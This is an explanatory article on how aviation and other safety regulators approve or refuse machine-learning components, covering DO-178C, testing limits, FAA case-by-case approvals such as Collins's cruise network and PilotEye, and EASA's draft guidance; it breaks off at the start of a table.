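# How aviation, medical device, rail and nuclear regulators accept or refuse machine learning

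## Why learned components do not fit existing safety rules

Aviation, medical device, rail and nuclear regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to enter service. Much of what they examine is now software, and their rules were developed around software that engineers write line by line. In machine learning, an algorithm instead adjusts a large set of numbers until a program's outputs match example data. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from this training. In aviation, engineers have built learned components to recognise runway signs in camera images, interpret air traffic control speech and choose an escape manoeuvre when two aircraft come too close.

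Some learned components work well, but regulators have difficulty with the evidence for their safety. Developers usually justify safety-critical software largely by showing how each piece of it meets a written requirement, and a learned component has no pieces that correspond to requirements. Regulators have responded by approving single products case by case, writing new standards, limiting learned components to functions where failure does little harm, or refusing them. Aviation has documented the underlying problem in the most detail, and the other three sectors have broadly similar rules.

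### How regulators approve ordinary software

To get an aircraft approved, engineers first list the ways each of its functions could fail and grade each failure by its effect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sorts failures into five grades in its guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) and limits how often a failure of each grade may happen. A catastrophic failure, one that kills two or more people and usually destroys the aircraft, must have a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less, and no single fault may cause it. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from dividing a target of one accident per 10 million hours, for all systems together, among roughly 100 failure conditions that could each cause an accident.

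A criticality level is a grade based on how bad a failure would be, and it determines how much evidence the applicant must provide. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL) from A to E. Rail and general industrial standards use safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest, and rail adds "basic integrity" below 1.

| Effect of the failure | Ceiling per flight hour (order of magnitude) | DAL | What tests of the software's structure must cover |
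|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | Statements, decisions, and each condition's separate effect |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | Statements and decisions |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | Statements |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ (no calculation needed) | D | Nothing |
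| No safety effect | None | E | Nothing |

Evidence has to take this graded form because nobody can test a complex system completely. The FAA notes that engineers may be unable to determine all of its states, or that it may need too many tests to be practical. The applicant therefore uses development assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show that errors in requirements, design and implementation were found and corrected.

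The standard used in practice for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. It lists objectives for each software level, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) tells applicants who use DO-178C to satisfy every objective that applies to their software's level.

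Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. Down the left arm, they turn system requirements into high-level software requirements (what the software must do), then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then into source code. Up the right arm, they test the code against the low-level requirements, the assembled software against the high-level ones, and the installed system against the system requirements. They also keep traceability records, which link each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement may do something nobody asked for.

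Structural coverage is a second check on the same danger. It measures how much of the code the tests ran. Suppose a requirement calls for a warning when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, and a programmer writes this as one "if" with two conditions. A single test with both conditions true runs every statement. Decision coverage needs a further test in which the warning stays silent. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, needs three tests, which together show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The last column of the table shows which measure applies at which level, according to *DO-178B Certifications for avionics software with Testwell CTC++ Test Coverage Analyzer*, a page by the tool vendor Verifysoft. If tests written from the requirements leave some code unexecuted, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code contains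 something extra. According to an FAA research report, the purposes of structural coverage are to measure how complete the requirements-based tests are and to support the claim that the software has no unintended function.

### What a neural network breaks

A neural network is a short program with a long list of numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output on. Training sets the weights, and almost everything the network does depends on them.

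The difficulty begins with requirements, at the top of the V. An engineer can specify that a component must identify runway signs with a given accuracy in given weather, but cannot write the rule that leads from pixels to a sign. If engineers could write that rule, they would have little reason to train a network. The example data take the place of the missing requirement. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, a European study quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), describes the link from requirements to implementation as statistical. Regulators then need answers to questions that did not arise under DO-178C. AVSI (2020), an aerospace research cooperative, listed several, including how to determine that a training set is correct and complete, and when a change to a sensor or to the network makes retraining necessary.

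Learned components also fail to meet traceability requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through DO-178C objective by objective and concluded that nobody can in practice connect the value of a weight to a function that the network performs. They also considered treating the weights as configuration data, a DO-178C category that includes tables and databases. But the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the data, which is feasible for a small table but not for a large network.

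A neural network can reach full structural coverage with almost no testing. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. The program has hardly any branches, so every input runs through the same multiplications, and full coverage does not show whether the tests explored the network's behaviour. Researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed statements. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a few training examples can bring that count to 100% as well, while a much stricter measure is computationally intractable.

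Together, these losses remove engineers' means of catching unintended behaviour. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an example from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, where Cofer's team used a mathematical verification tool on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away, as it should, when two aircraft flying in the same direction came dangerously close, but it did not do so at the minimum distance from an oncoming aircraft. No line of code was wrong, and a coverage report would not have revealed the problem.

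How much this matters depends on the criticality level. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained network itself as a low-level requirement. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the parts of the standard that a network cannot satisfy do not apply there, and they conclude that a developer can meet every Level D objective with ordinary methods. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the analysis to Level C, where those objectives do apply. It finds that identifying which requirements the network has added is practically infeasible, and it finds no relevant measure of coverage. These are researchers' readings of the standard, and a regulator may read it more strictly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) surveys such work and finds that selected applications are compatible with conventional methods up to Level C, but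 not above it.

Their own experiment covers a case in which most of the misfit goes away. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that look up the best advisory for each situation in a huge table. Even a heavily reduced version of one table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, but a neural network can compress the table. Christensen and colleagues trained networks on simplified open-source versions, compared the output with the table at every grid point, and stored each point where a network erred in a small correction list that the system consults first. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the list supplied the rest. Together, the networks and correction lists were smaller than the original tables by almost three orders of magnitude for horizontal manoeuvres and by more than one for vertical manoeuvres.

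That works because the table is a complete specification, with a right answer for every case. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the experiment, and real aircraft also fly between grid points. A bigger limit is that few learned components have such a table, since nobody can list, for example, every image of a runway with its correct label.

### What a frozen network keeps

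The analyses of Levels C and D assume a static model, which engineers freeze before use. An adaptive model keeps changing in service. The FAA calls these "learned" and "learning" AI, respectively. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) explain in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* that developers update a static model by replacing it with another static model trained offline. Each version stays fixed long enough to be examined. An adaptive model soon differs from the one described in the evidence that the regulator accepted at approval. Dmitriev and colleagues left adaptive models out of their analysis because of the complexity they add.

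A static network is as repeatable as other software. Given the same input on the same hardware, it does the same arithmetic and returns the same output, so testers and accident investigators can reproduce a failure. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* disputes this for trained systems in general, but its example is sampling-based decoding, in which a language model picks each next word at random from the likely candidates. Sign classifiers and collision-avoidance networks do not pick their outputs at random.

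Repeatability concerns only identical inputs. Cofer writes that a developer must also show that the network behaves properly on inputs between its training examples, that a small disturbance does not cause a large change in output, and that the network handles inputs near the edge of its operational design domain. This domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which the developer offers evidence. Large parts of the existing rules carry over unchanged, including planning, version control and quality assurance, which apply to weights and data sets much as they do to code.

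### What testing alone can prove

There is a hard mathematical limit on what an applicant can show by testing a component as a black box, an approach they might take when examining its internals yields little evidence.

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that trials are independent and resemble real use. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. To find the largest *p* still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05. Then *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is

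*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a component runs for 3,000 hours without failure, its failure rate is, at 95% confidence, below about one in 1,000 hours, which is aviation's limit for minor failures. Showing that it meets the limit for major failures, 10⁻⁵ per hour, takes 300,000 failure-free hours. For catastrophic failures, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and showing this takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single unit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

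The result is old and not specific to machine learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated it at NASA for ordinary programs. They took a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, and found that a system that just met it would run on average for about 1.14 million years before its first failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. In the same year Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run *t₀* hours without failure should put the probability of another *t* hours without failure at *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). A program must therefore run for a billion hours without failure before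 the observer can give it a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

Repairing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. A fix may introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence that it has not requires running the program for a long time again. Retraining a neural network makes this harder, because it can change every weight at once. An applicant also cannot simply build two versions and multiply their failure rates together. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately developed versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for any developer to handle.

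Some systems need less testing to show that they meet their reliability targets. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so its reliability is naturally measured in failures per demand rather than per hour. A target of 10⁻⁴ per demand needs about 30,000 failure-free demands, which a single test rig simulating one demand a minute would finish in three weeks. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Confidence in the results then depends on the test equipment and on the method used to judge whether each answer was right. Targets can also be far stricter than 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Strigini cite 10⁻⁷ for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, and 10⁻⁹ for the one in a proposed successor.

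Testing alone cannot show that ordinary software at DAL A, aviation's highest design assurance level, meets the safety rule. Regulators accept such software because process evidence (requirements, traces, reviews, coverage) makes up for what testing cannot show. Much of that evidence is unavailable for a learned component, so regulators would have to rely on testing, which is too weak for the highest levels.

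The quality of the old evidence is itself in dispute. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable product, and that the profession has collected little hard data on how well its methods work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the passage explaining that DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability because the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence. On this view, regulators compare learned components with a benchmark that nobody has measured. The best reply, also in the 2011 retrospective, is that careful process is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, which is different from evidence that its faults are rare. A small, fully traced program could plausibly be free of faults, but a network that misreads 3% of its test images plainly is not, so its developer has to argue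 about how often it errs and how the rest of the system handles the errors.

### Four responses

When nobody can prove that a system meets its target, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices: deploying it with limited confidence, not deploying it, or setting a looser requirement, at least early in its working life. Regulators treat learned components in four ways that come close to these choices.

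Case-by-case approval works within the existing rules, many of which state an outcome and leave the method open. A means of compliance is a method the regulator accepts for showing that a product satisfies a rule. The FAA presents DO-178C as one acceptable means among possible others, so an applicant with a learned component can propose a different one. Where the existing rules don't cover a novel feature, the regulator can write a special condition, an extra requirement for that one product. The FAA records how it and an applicant settle a novel question in an issue paper. Guidance from 2013, since cancelled, shows that the FAA had used project-specific issue papers for ordinary software to make its expectations clear to applicants working with the older DO-178B. Case-by-case approval lets a product proceed without waiting for new rules, but each settlement covers one project, and the next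 applicant may have to argue much of it again.

Developing a new standard spreads the cost of adapting to machine learning across the industry. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new one would need. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has since been drafting it as ED-324/ARP6983, with a W-shaped development process that adds a learning phase to the usual V-shaped one. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects European regulators to recognise it as a means of compliance. Dmitriev and colleagues warned in 2022 that reaching consensus could take many years, as it had for DO-178C.

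Restricting learned components to functions where failure does little harm makes the evidence easier to produce, because the objectives a network cannot meet no longer apply and the required testing drops from billions of hours to thousands. Cofer would start at Level D, treating the software as a black box, but would also allow sufficiently simple networks at higher levels. Unlike a camera-based network, a component with a few numerical inputs, each with a known range, might qualify even at Level A if formal proof or very dense testing can rule out unintended behaviour.

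Regulators refuse learned components either through a rule or, as in European rail, through a standard that advises against the technique. The refusal often applies to a particular function rather than a whole industry. For example, a nuclear operator may use a learned system to plan maintenance but have none in its shutdown system.

A single regime can use several of these responses at once. Aviation regulators can decide individual applications while a committee drafts the general standard and the first candidates come from low-criticality functions. The same authority could approve a learned component at DAL D and reject one at DAL A on the same aircraft.

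## United States aviation: approval one application at a time

The FAA approves learned components mainly case by case, agreeing with each applicant on a means of compliance that is recorded in an issue paper. The underlying rules still apply, so a system must perform its intended function and must not create an unacceptable hazard. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for static learned components.

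### A network that suggests altitudes

The avionics maker Collins Aerospace took a small neural network through this process. The network performs the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilots. This altitude changes as the aircraft burns fuel. An existing algorithm does the same job but needs much more computing.

Collins picked the function because a failure would do little harm. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the function is at DAL D, the level for failures with minor effects, because it only makes recommendations and the pilot decides. The FAA and Collins could therefore work out what evidence a neural network needs without exposing flights to much risk. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the function offered pilots no new capability and that the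 company wanted to test the certification path itself (Evans, *Certifying the Future*, 2025).

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The paper also described the training data, how the company had collected and selected them, and the tools and settings used in training. It gave test results for accuracy and reliability against the function's requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence would show compliance with the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which records the method. Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year.

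The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of aircraft equipment, so Collins can use the method in more than one product. However, it covers only this network's implementation of the cruise function. It establishes how to show compliance but does not certify any aircraft that carries the function.

Although the network was a small part of a larger software package, Collins had to meet all the requirements of the assurance level assigned to the function, as it would have with ordinary code. The requirements at that level, DAL D, are light, so the case shows little about how the FAA would treat a network whose failure could injure someone. The detailed account also comes partly from the applicant's side, since Cofer works at Collins.

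### Why a copy is easier to check

The cruise network imitates an algorithm that engineers already understand, so a tester can run both for any flight condition and compare their outputs. Nobody has to label data by hand, and adding test cases takes only computing time.

The bound from the previous section, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, shows how much this helps. Suppose a tester draws 3 million flight conditions at random, and the network stays within tolerance of the algorithm on all of them. At 95% confidence, it exceeds the tolerance on fewer than one in a million conditions drawn the same way. The bound applies to real flights only if the sample resembles them, but when a function's inputs are numbers with known ranges, a tester can also deliberately test unlikely combinations.

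The collision-avoidance tables of ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family for uncrewed aircraft, were a harder function for researchers to copy. To build the tables, engineers start with a probability model of how aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond. They set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing or reversing an alert. Dynamic programming, an optimisation method, then works backwards from the moment of collision to calculate a score for every possible advisory in every situation. For horizontal manoeuvres, the tables cover 120 million situations, each defined by seven variables such as distance, heading and speed. With five possible advisories for each situation, the tables hold 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 gigabytes.

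In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen tried to compress this table to fit avionics already in service. Modern hardware could hold the full table, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. They estimated that the older computers could hold anything under 120 megabytes. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of situations. A neural network took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's original size.

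In many situations the best and second-best advisories have almost the same score, so even a network that copies the scores closely can turn "weak left" into "weak right". Julian and colleagues therefore gave a heavier penalty to errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised a competitor's. For the turning advisories, this increased agreement with the table from 72–74% to 90–94%.

In simulations of millions of encounters, the compressed system did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. The network smooths out the table's jumps between grid points. Whether a difference between the two counts as an error depends on the specification. If the specification is the table itself, every difference is an error that the developer must correct or justify. If the specification is to avoid collisions with few needless alerts, some differences are improvements, but the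 developer has to show that by simulation, which covers only a finite number of encounters.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used verification tools to bound a network's outputs over whole regions of the input space, then calculated every way an encounter could unfold if the aircraft followed the network's advice. They proved that networks modelled on ACAS X were safe, provided that the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed limits. With looser limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

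Other researchers have tried to prove that a network agrees with the table everywhere. Christensen and colleagues, whose correction lists make a network match its table at every grid point, describe an earlier team that checked agreement across whole boxes of the input space, including between grid values. That team did so for only one pair of aircraft speeds and one time to conflict. Existing proof methods either cover the whole problem or run fast enough to be practical, but not both.

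ACAS X, the standard that regulators accepted, stores its logic as a numeric table rather than a neural network, and the aircraft's computer consults the table directly, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). The paper mentions compressing the table with a neural network only as recent research, although Kochenderfer, a co-author, helped develop the technique. A table has practical advantages for approval. Manufacturers of the older system, TCAS, had to translate a complicated set of rules into code, whereas with ACAS X they program a lookup and update it by uploading a new table.

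The FAA counts ACAS X among the existing uses of AI in aviation and attributes its logic to machine learning. This description is loose because dynamic programming computes the system's table of advisories from a model that engineers wrote. Regulators have accepted logic that no engineer wrote by hand, but anyone can inspect the finished table entry by entry to see the advisory for a given situation.

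### PilotEye: detecting traffic by camera

The American avionics manufacturer Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean developed PilotEye to find aircraft, birds, gliders and parachutes in images from a camera mounted on the aeroplane, including traffic that sends out no radio signal. The system has no algorithm or table to copy. It alerts the pilot but does not steer. The companies are seeking approval at DAL C, the level for software whose failure could significantly reduce safety margins, which is one level above the cruise function.

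PilotEye's network is static, as Collins's is, and Daedalean tests every update before installation on the ground. PilotEye and Collins's product differ mainly in where the right answers come from. Daedalean collects video on flights over different regions, and someone must identify what was in the sky in each image. At the panel that Evans reports, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation described the resulting burden on developers, who must prove that the data represent the weather, lighting and geometry in which the aircraft will fly.

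Flight data are also scarcer than data an algorithm can generate. At the same panel, Jon Damush, chief executive of the avionics company uAvionix, said that engineers at Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 air-to-air encounters to train a similar detector. If a company kept that many for testing and its detector missed none, the same bound would give a miss rate of up to 3/17,000, or about one in 5,700 encounters. Collecting 3 million encounters would take a vast flying programme, whereas a computer could generate 3 million examples for a cruise-altitude function overnight.

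Certification has taken much longer than Collins's agreement. The application dates from December 2021, and the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have been reviewing the product at the same time to keep their approaches aligned. FAA software reviews normally involve four audits, on planning, development, verification and final certification. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, a sponsored article, reported that two of the four were complete and predicted certification by the end of the year. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, a magazine article from that autumn, also reported two complete and said the third had started in the summer. Almost four years after the application, the project had therefore not completed the verification audit, the stage where a neural network differs most from ordinary software.

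Destinus, a Dutch maker of uncrewed aircraft for civil and military customers, announced in August 2025 that it would buy Daedalean. Aerospace Testing International reported in January 2026 that the purchase was complete, for about $225 million. Destinus said that Daedalean would continue its civil work and that the purchase would also speed up military uses, including target-seeking technology for interceptors and cruise missiles. Daedalean's former chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, now oversees military programmes at Destinus. Military sales give the technology a market that does not depend on a civil certificate.

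PilotEye apparently remains uncertified as of December 2026. Its target date of late 2025 has passed, and there is no mention of a certificate in the report of the completed sale, which would have been a natural place to announce one.

### The FAA's roadmap

These two projects closely follow the seven principles in the FAA's 2024 roadmap, although the FAA did not design its approach around them. The first principle is to use existing aviation requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. Human factors specialists therefore still handle questions about how pilots react to automation, whether or not it contains a neural network. The second principle limits the roadmap to safety. Bias in training data matters to the FAA if, for example, it makes a pilot-health monitor work less well for some ethnic groups, but broader social questions about AI fall outside the agency's authority.

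The third principle is to avoid describing AI as if it were a person. The FAA wants the designer to be legally responsible for failures, and calling an AI a "copilot" makes that responsibility unclear. The term may also lead pilots to expect the system to fail the way a human colleague would.

The fourth guiding principle in the FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" (static) AI from "learning" (adaptive) AI. The roadmap treats assuring adaptive models as a research topic for at least three more years.

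Two further principles explain why small projects come first. The FAA wants to gain experience incrementally, and it wants to use the safety continuum, the range of risk that society accepts in different kinds of flying. Society expects the highest safety on scheduled passenger flights and less on experimental aircraft and small drones. The agency suggests that DAL D may be enough on a small drone even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control, which on an airliner would require DAL A. A developer can therefore give a network a more important function by starting on an aircraft that endangers fewer people.

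The roadmap's last principle is to rely on industry consensus standards as they become available. The FAA thought that, with focused research, harmonised methods for high-criticality static models might be possible in three to five years. It presented the roadmap as Version I and planned to revise it periodically.

### Measuring the finished model

The FAA has been more specific in technical meetings with industry. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six properties of a trained model that the FAA expects applicants to address. An applicant must turn each property into requirements for its own system and then provide evidence that the deployed model meets them. The right-hand column applies the properties to a camera system like PilotEye.

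| Property | What it covers | Difficulty for a camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Someone must establish what each image shows |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Limits such as "light haze" are hard to define |
| Expected error | The size of the errors on new inputs, as a statistic | Future flights must resemble the recorded ones |
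| Level of confidence | How far to trust the calculated output, as a statistic | Independent encounters are few |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | An image can change in an enormous number of ways |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Nobody can list all valid images |

Most of these are routine calculations for a network that copies an algorithm, which helps explain why Collins could settle its case in little more than a year.

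The list also reflects the FAA's preference for testing the finished model over auditing how the developer made it. The agency has objected that the draft international standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, puts too much emphasis on development processes. In its roadmap, the agency also foresees a separate industry standard for validating some learned components as black boxes. A good argument for this approach is that a developer can document every training step and still produce a poor network, whereas testing measures the error rate of the network that will fly.

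The preference for measuring a finished model is harder to defend as criticality rises, because such measurements have the same limit as any other black-box testing. They can also miss a rare flaw, such as the one that formal analysis found in the collision-avoidance network Cofer described.

The FAA has worked with NASA on a scheme called Overarching Properties, under which a developer argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers the last of these, which it calls innocuity, the largest challenge for AI. None of the six measured properties fully establishes innocuity, although sensitivity and behaviour outside the design domain come closest.

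The Aerospace Industries Association, a manufacturers' trade group, asks regulators in its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* to judge a learned component by its role in the whole system and not to regulate the model itself. It also wants the same requirements for any two systems with the same risk, whatever technology they use. A list of six properties for the model alone seems to conflict with both requests. The FAA can answer that ordinary software provides traceability and meaningful coverage results, and that a neural network has to provide something in their place.

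### How single decisions become general rules

The FAA plans to develop general policy from its agreements with individual applicants. Under the roadmap, it first agrees on issue papers with several applicants. Once its position on a type of use is stable, it writes a certification position paper. It planned to start writing these in early 2026. Advisory circulars, in which the agency tells the whole industry what it accepts, come later, and the roadmap gives no date for them.

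The FAA has long issued special conditions in a similar way. It issued some for ZeroAvia's electric aircraft engine because its rules were not written for a high-voltage electric motor as the main source of propulsion. The FAA explains in that document that special conditions become part of the certification basis, the set of requirements that the product must meet. They also cover later models on the same certificate that have the same feature, but another manufacturer with a similar motor would need its own special conditions.

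When the same feature keeps appearing in applications, the FAA can write the repeated conditions into its general rules. On June 26, 2026, it proposed doing this for Part 25, its airworthiness standards for large transport aeroplanes. The FAA expects the change to reduce the cost and time of certification by reducing the number of special conditions, exemptions and findings of equivalent safety. NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026) says the proposal covers recurring decisions on cabin interiors, evacuation, placards and security. Ryan's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (2026) also lists medical stretchers, lavatory fire protection and controls for reverse thrust. The FAA later extended the comment deadline to September 24, and its *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated in mid-September, lists no final rule.

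None of these topics concerns machine learning, but the proposal shows how the process works and how much repetition it needs. The process looks slower in cybersecurity, which is closer to software. The FAA has proposed a general standard to replace the special conditions it writes for aircraft whose electronics connect to outside networks. But ARSA (2026), an association of aircraft repair businesses, lists a new special condition of this kind from June 1, 2026, for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200.

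Learned components may never need their own rule. If the FAA is right that its existing performance-based rules suffice, it could use an advisory circular to accept a method for showing that these components comply, as it does with DO-178C for ordinary software. Issuing a circular is simpler than amending Part 25, but the agency still needs enough settled cases to write one.

### Can the next applicant use the result?

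Critics can fairly call this approach slow. Two rounds of audits on PilotEye took more than three years. There is also pressure in Congress over new aircraft designs in general. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a bill, the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, that aims to improve certification even where no standards yet exist for air taxis and their components.

The approach is also opaque. Special conditions appear in the Federal Register, the government's public journal, where outsiders can read and comment on them. Issue papers usually stay between the FAA and the applicant because they can contain proprietary information. The industry knows that Collins and the FAA agreed on a method and broadly what evidence Collins offered, but a competitor cannot consult the issue paper and follow it. The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable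 methods is a barrier to adoption. Bezzecchi and colleagues think the cost of satisfying American and European authorities separately could also make some products uneconomic. They suggest that the FAA publish more detailed policy papers for common uses.

Supporters of the approach argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good general rules. Wes Ryan, who certified new technology at the FAA for 20 years and now works at Northrop Grumman, told the panel that the agency wants industry "to help teach the regulator" through actual projects. He sees the alternative as trying to regulate every possibility in advance. The manufacturers' association also favours starting small, and warns that regulators who move too quickly may produce national rules that nobody can reconcile afterwards.

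This reply is convincing if the lessons transfer, but so far they have transferred only partly. Ford concluded from the Collins project that aviation does not need to reinvent assurance, but *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American research project, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Both can be right, since Ford's example was a DAL D function with a known answer, while the research project covered uses such as autonomous flight control. The FAA's roadmap also distinguishes networks that solve equations efficiently from networks that interpret images or the aircraft's surroundings. An applicant whose network solves equations can now cite Collins's issue paper as a precedent, but one whose network relies on a camera will have no equivalent until PilotEye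 or a similar product passes its verification audit.

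## European aviation: guidance and standards before approvals

EASA chose to publish what it expects of learned components before approving products that contain them, so anyone can read several hundred pages of its guidance, whereas other companies cannot read the issue paper that Collins and the FAA agreed. Nearly seven years after EASA's first plan, its rules and the industry standard that would help applicants meet them are still in draft. EASA has apparently not yet approved an aircraft system that contains a learned component.

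### From a roadmap to draft rules

EASA published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. In it, the agency asked, among other questions, how to establish public trust in AI and how to prepare for its certification. EASA planned to write guidelines first, then turn them into regulations and accepted means of compliance, and later adapt these to fully autonomous flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this a top-down approach, in contrast to that of the FAA, which develops general policy from agreements on individual products.

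EASA developed the guidelines partly through two joint studies with Daedalean, the Swiss company behind PilotEye's detector. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and examined a system that guides landings using camera images. The second, which ended in May 2021, examined the detection of other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second study and summarises the first. Six of the report's authors worked at EASA and seven at Daedalean. The company was preparing products for certification, so a future applicant helped design the process EASA would use to judge it. But under the contract, the work created no expectation of approval, and it gave EASA experience it could hardly have gained alone.

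EASA's main guidance document is its concept paper on machine learning. The first version, published in December 2021, covers systems that assist a human. Issue 02, published in March 2024, adds systems that work alongside a human. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but it can apply the paper to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, the European counterpart of an issue paper.

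EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. Its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* sets out a plan for a generic framework first, then changes to the rules of each part of aviation. The list of rules to amend has 17 entries, including aircraft design, pilot licensing and ground handling. EASA published the generic part as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA says it responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which Article 108 of the act brings into aviation law. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal leaves room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

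Comments closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second notice, planned for 2026, is to connect the generic framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. It had not appeared by September and apparently still has not. Until EASA completes that step, the framework has no link to the rules for certifying a particular aircraft.

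In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns against rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their outputs. Taken literally, the second objection would exclude most neural networks. EASA accepts that complex networks will remain partly opaque and asks applicants for explanations, and for extra protection where those fall short.

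EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, before it had answered the comments on the notice. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. It also covers advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under the agency's current roadmap. The consultation ended on 12 August, and EASA's document page still lists the paper as "Proposed Issue 3".

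The interest in symbolic AI comes partly from applicants. EASA observed in Issue 02 that aviation's strict safety rules were pushing some of them back towards knowledge-based methods, whose rules engineers can inspect. Reinforcement learning can be harder to test, because a program that learned to fly by trial and error may have no list of correct actions for a tester to check its choices against, whereas a runway detector has a correct answer for each test image.

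### AI Levels and criticality levels

EASA grades AI systems by how they share decisions with people. EASA (2026) lists four levels in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, and the agency also divides Levels 1 to 3 into sublevels. The last column applies the levels to a camera used to find runways.

| AI Level | Division of work | What a runway camera might do |
|---|---|---|
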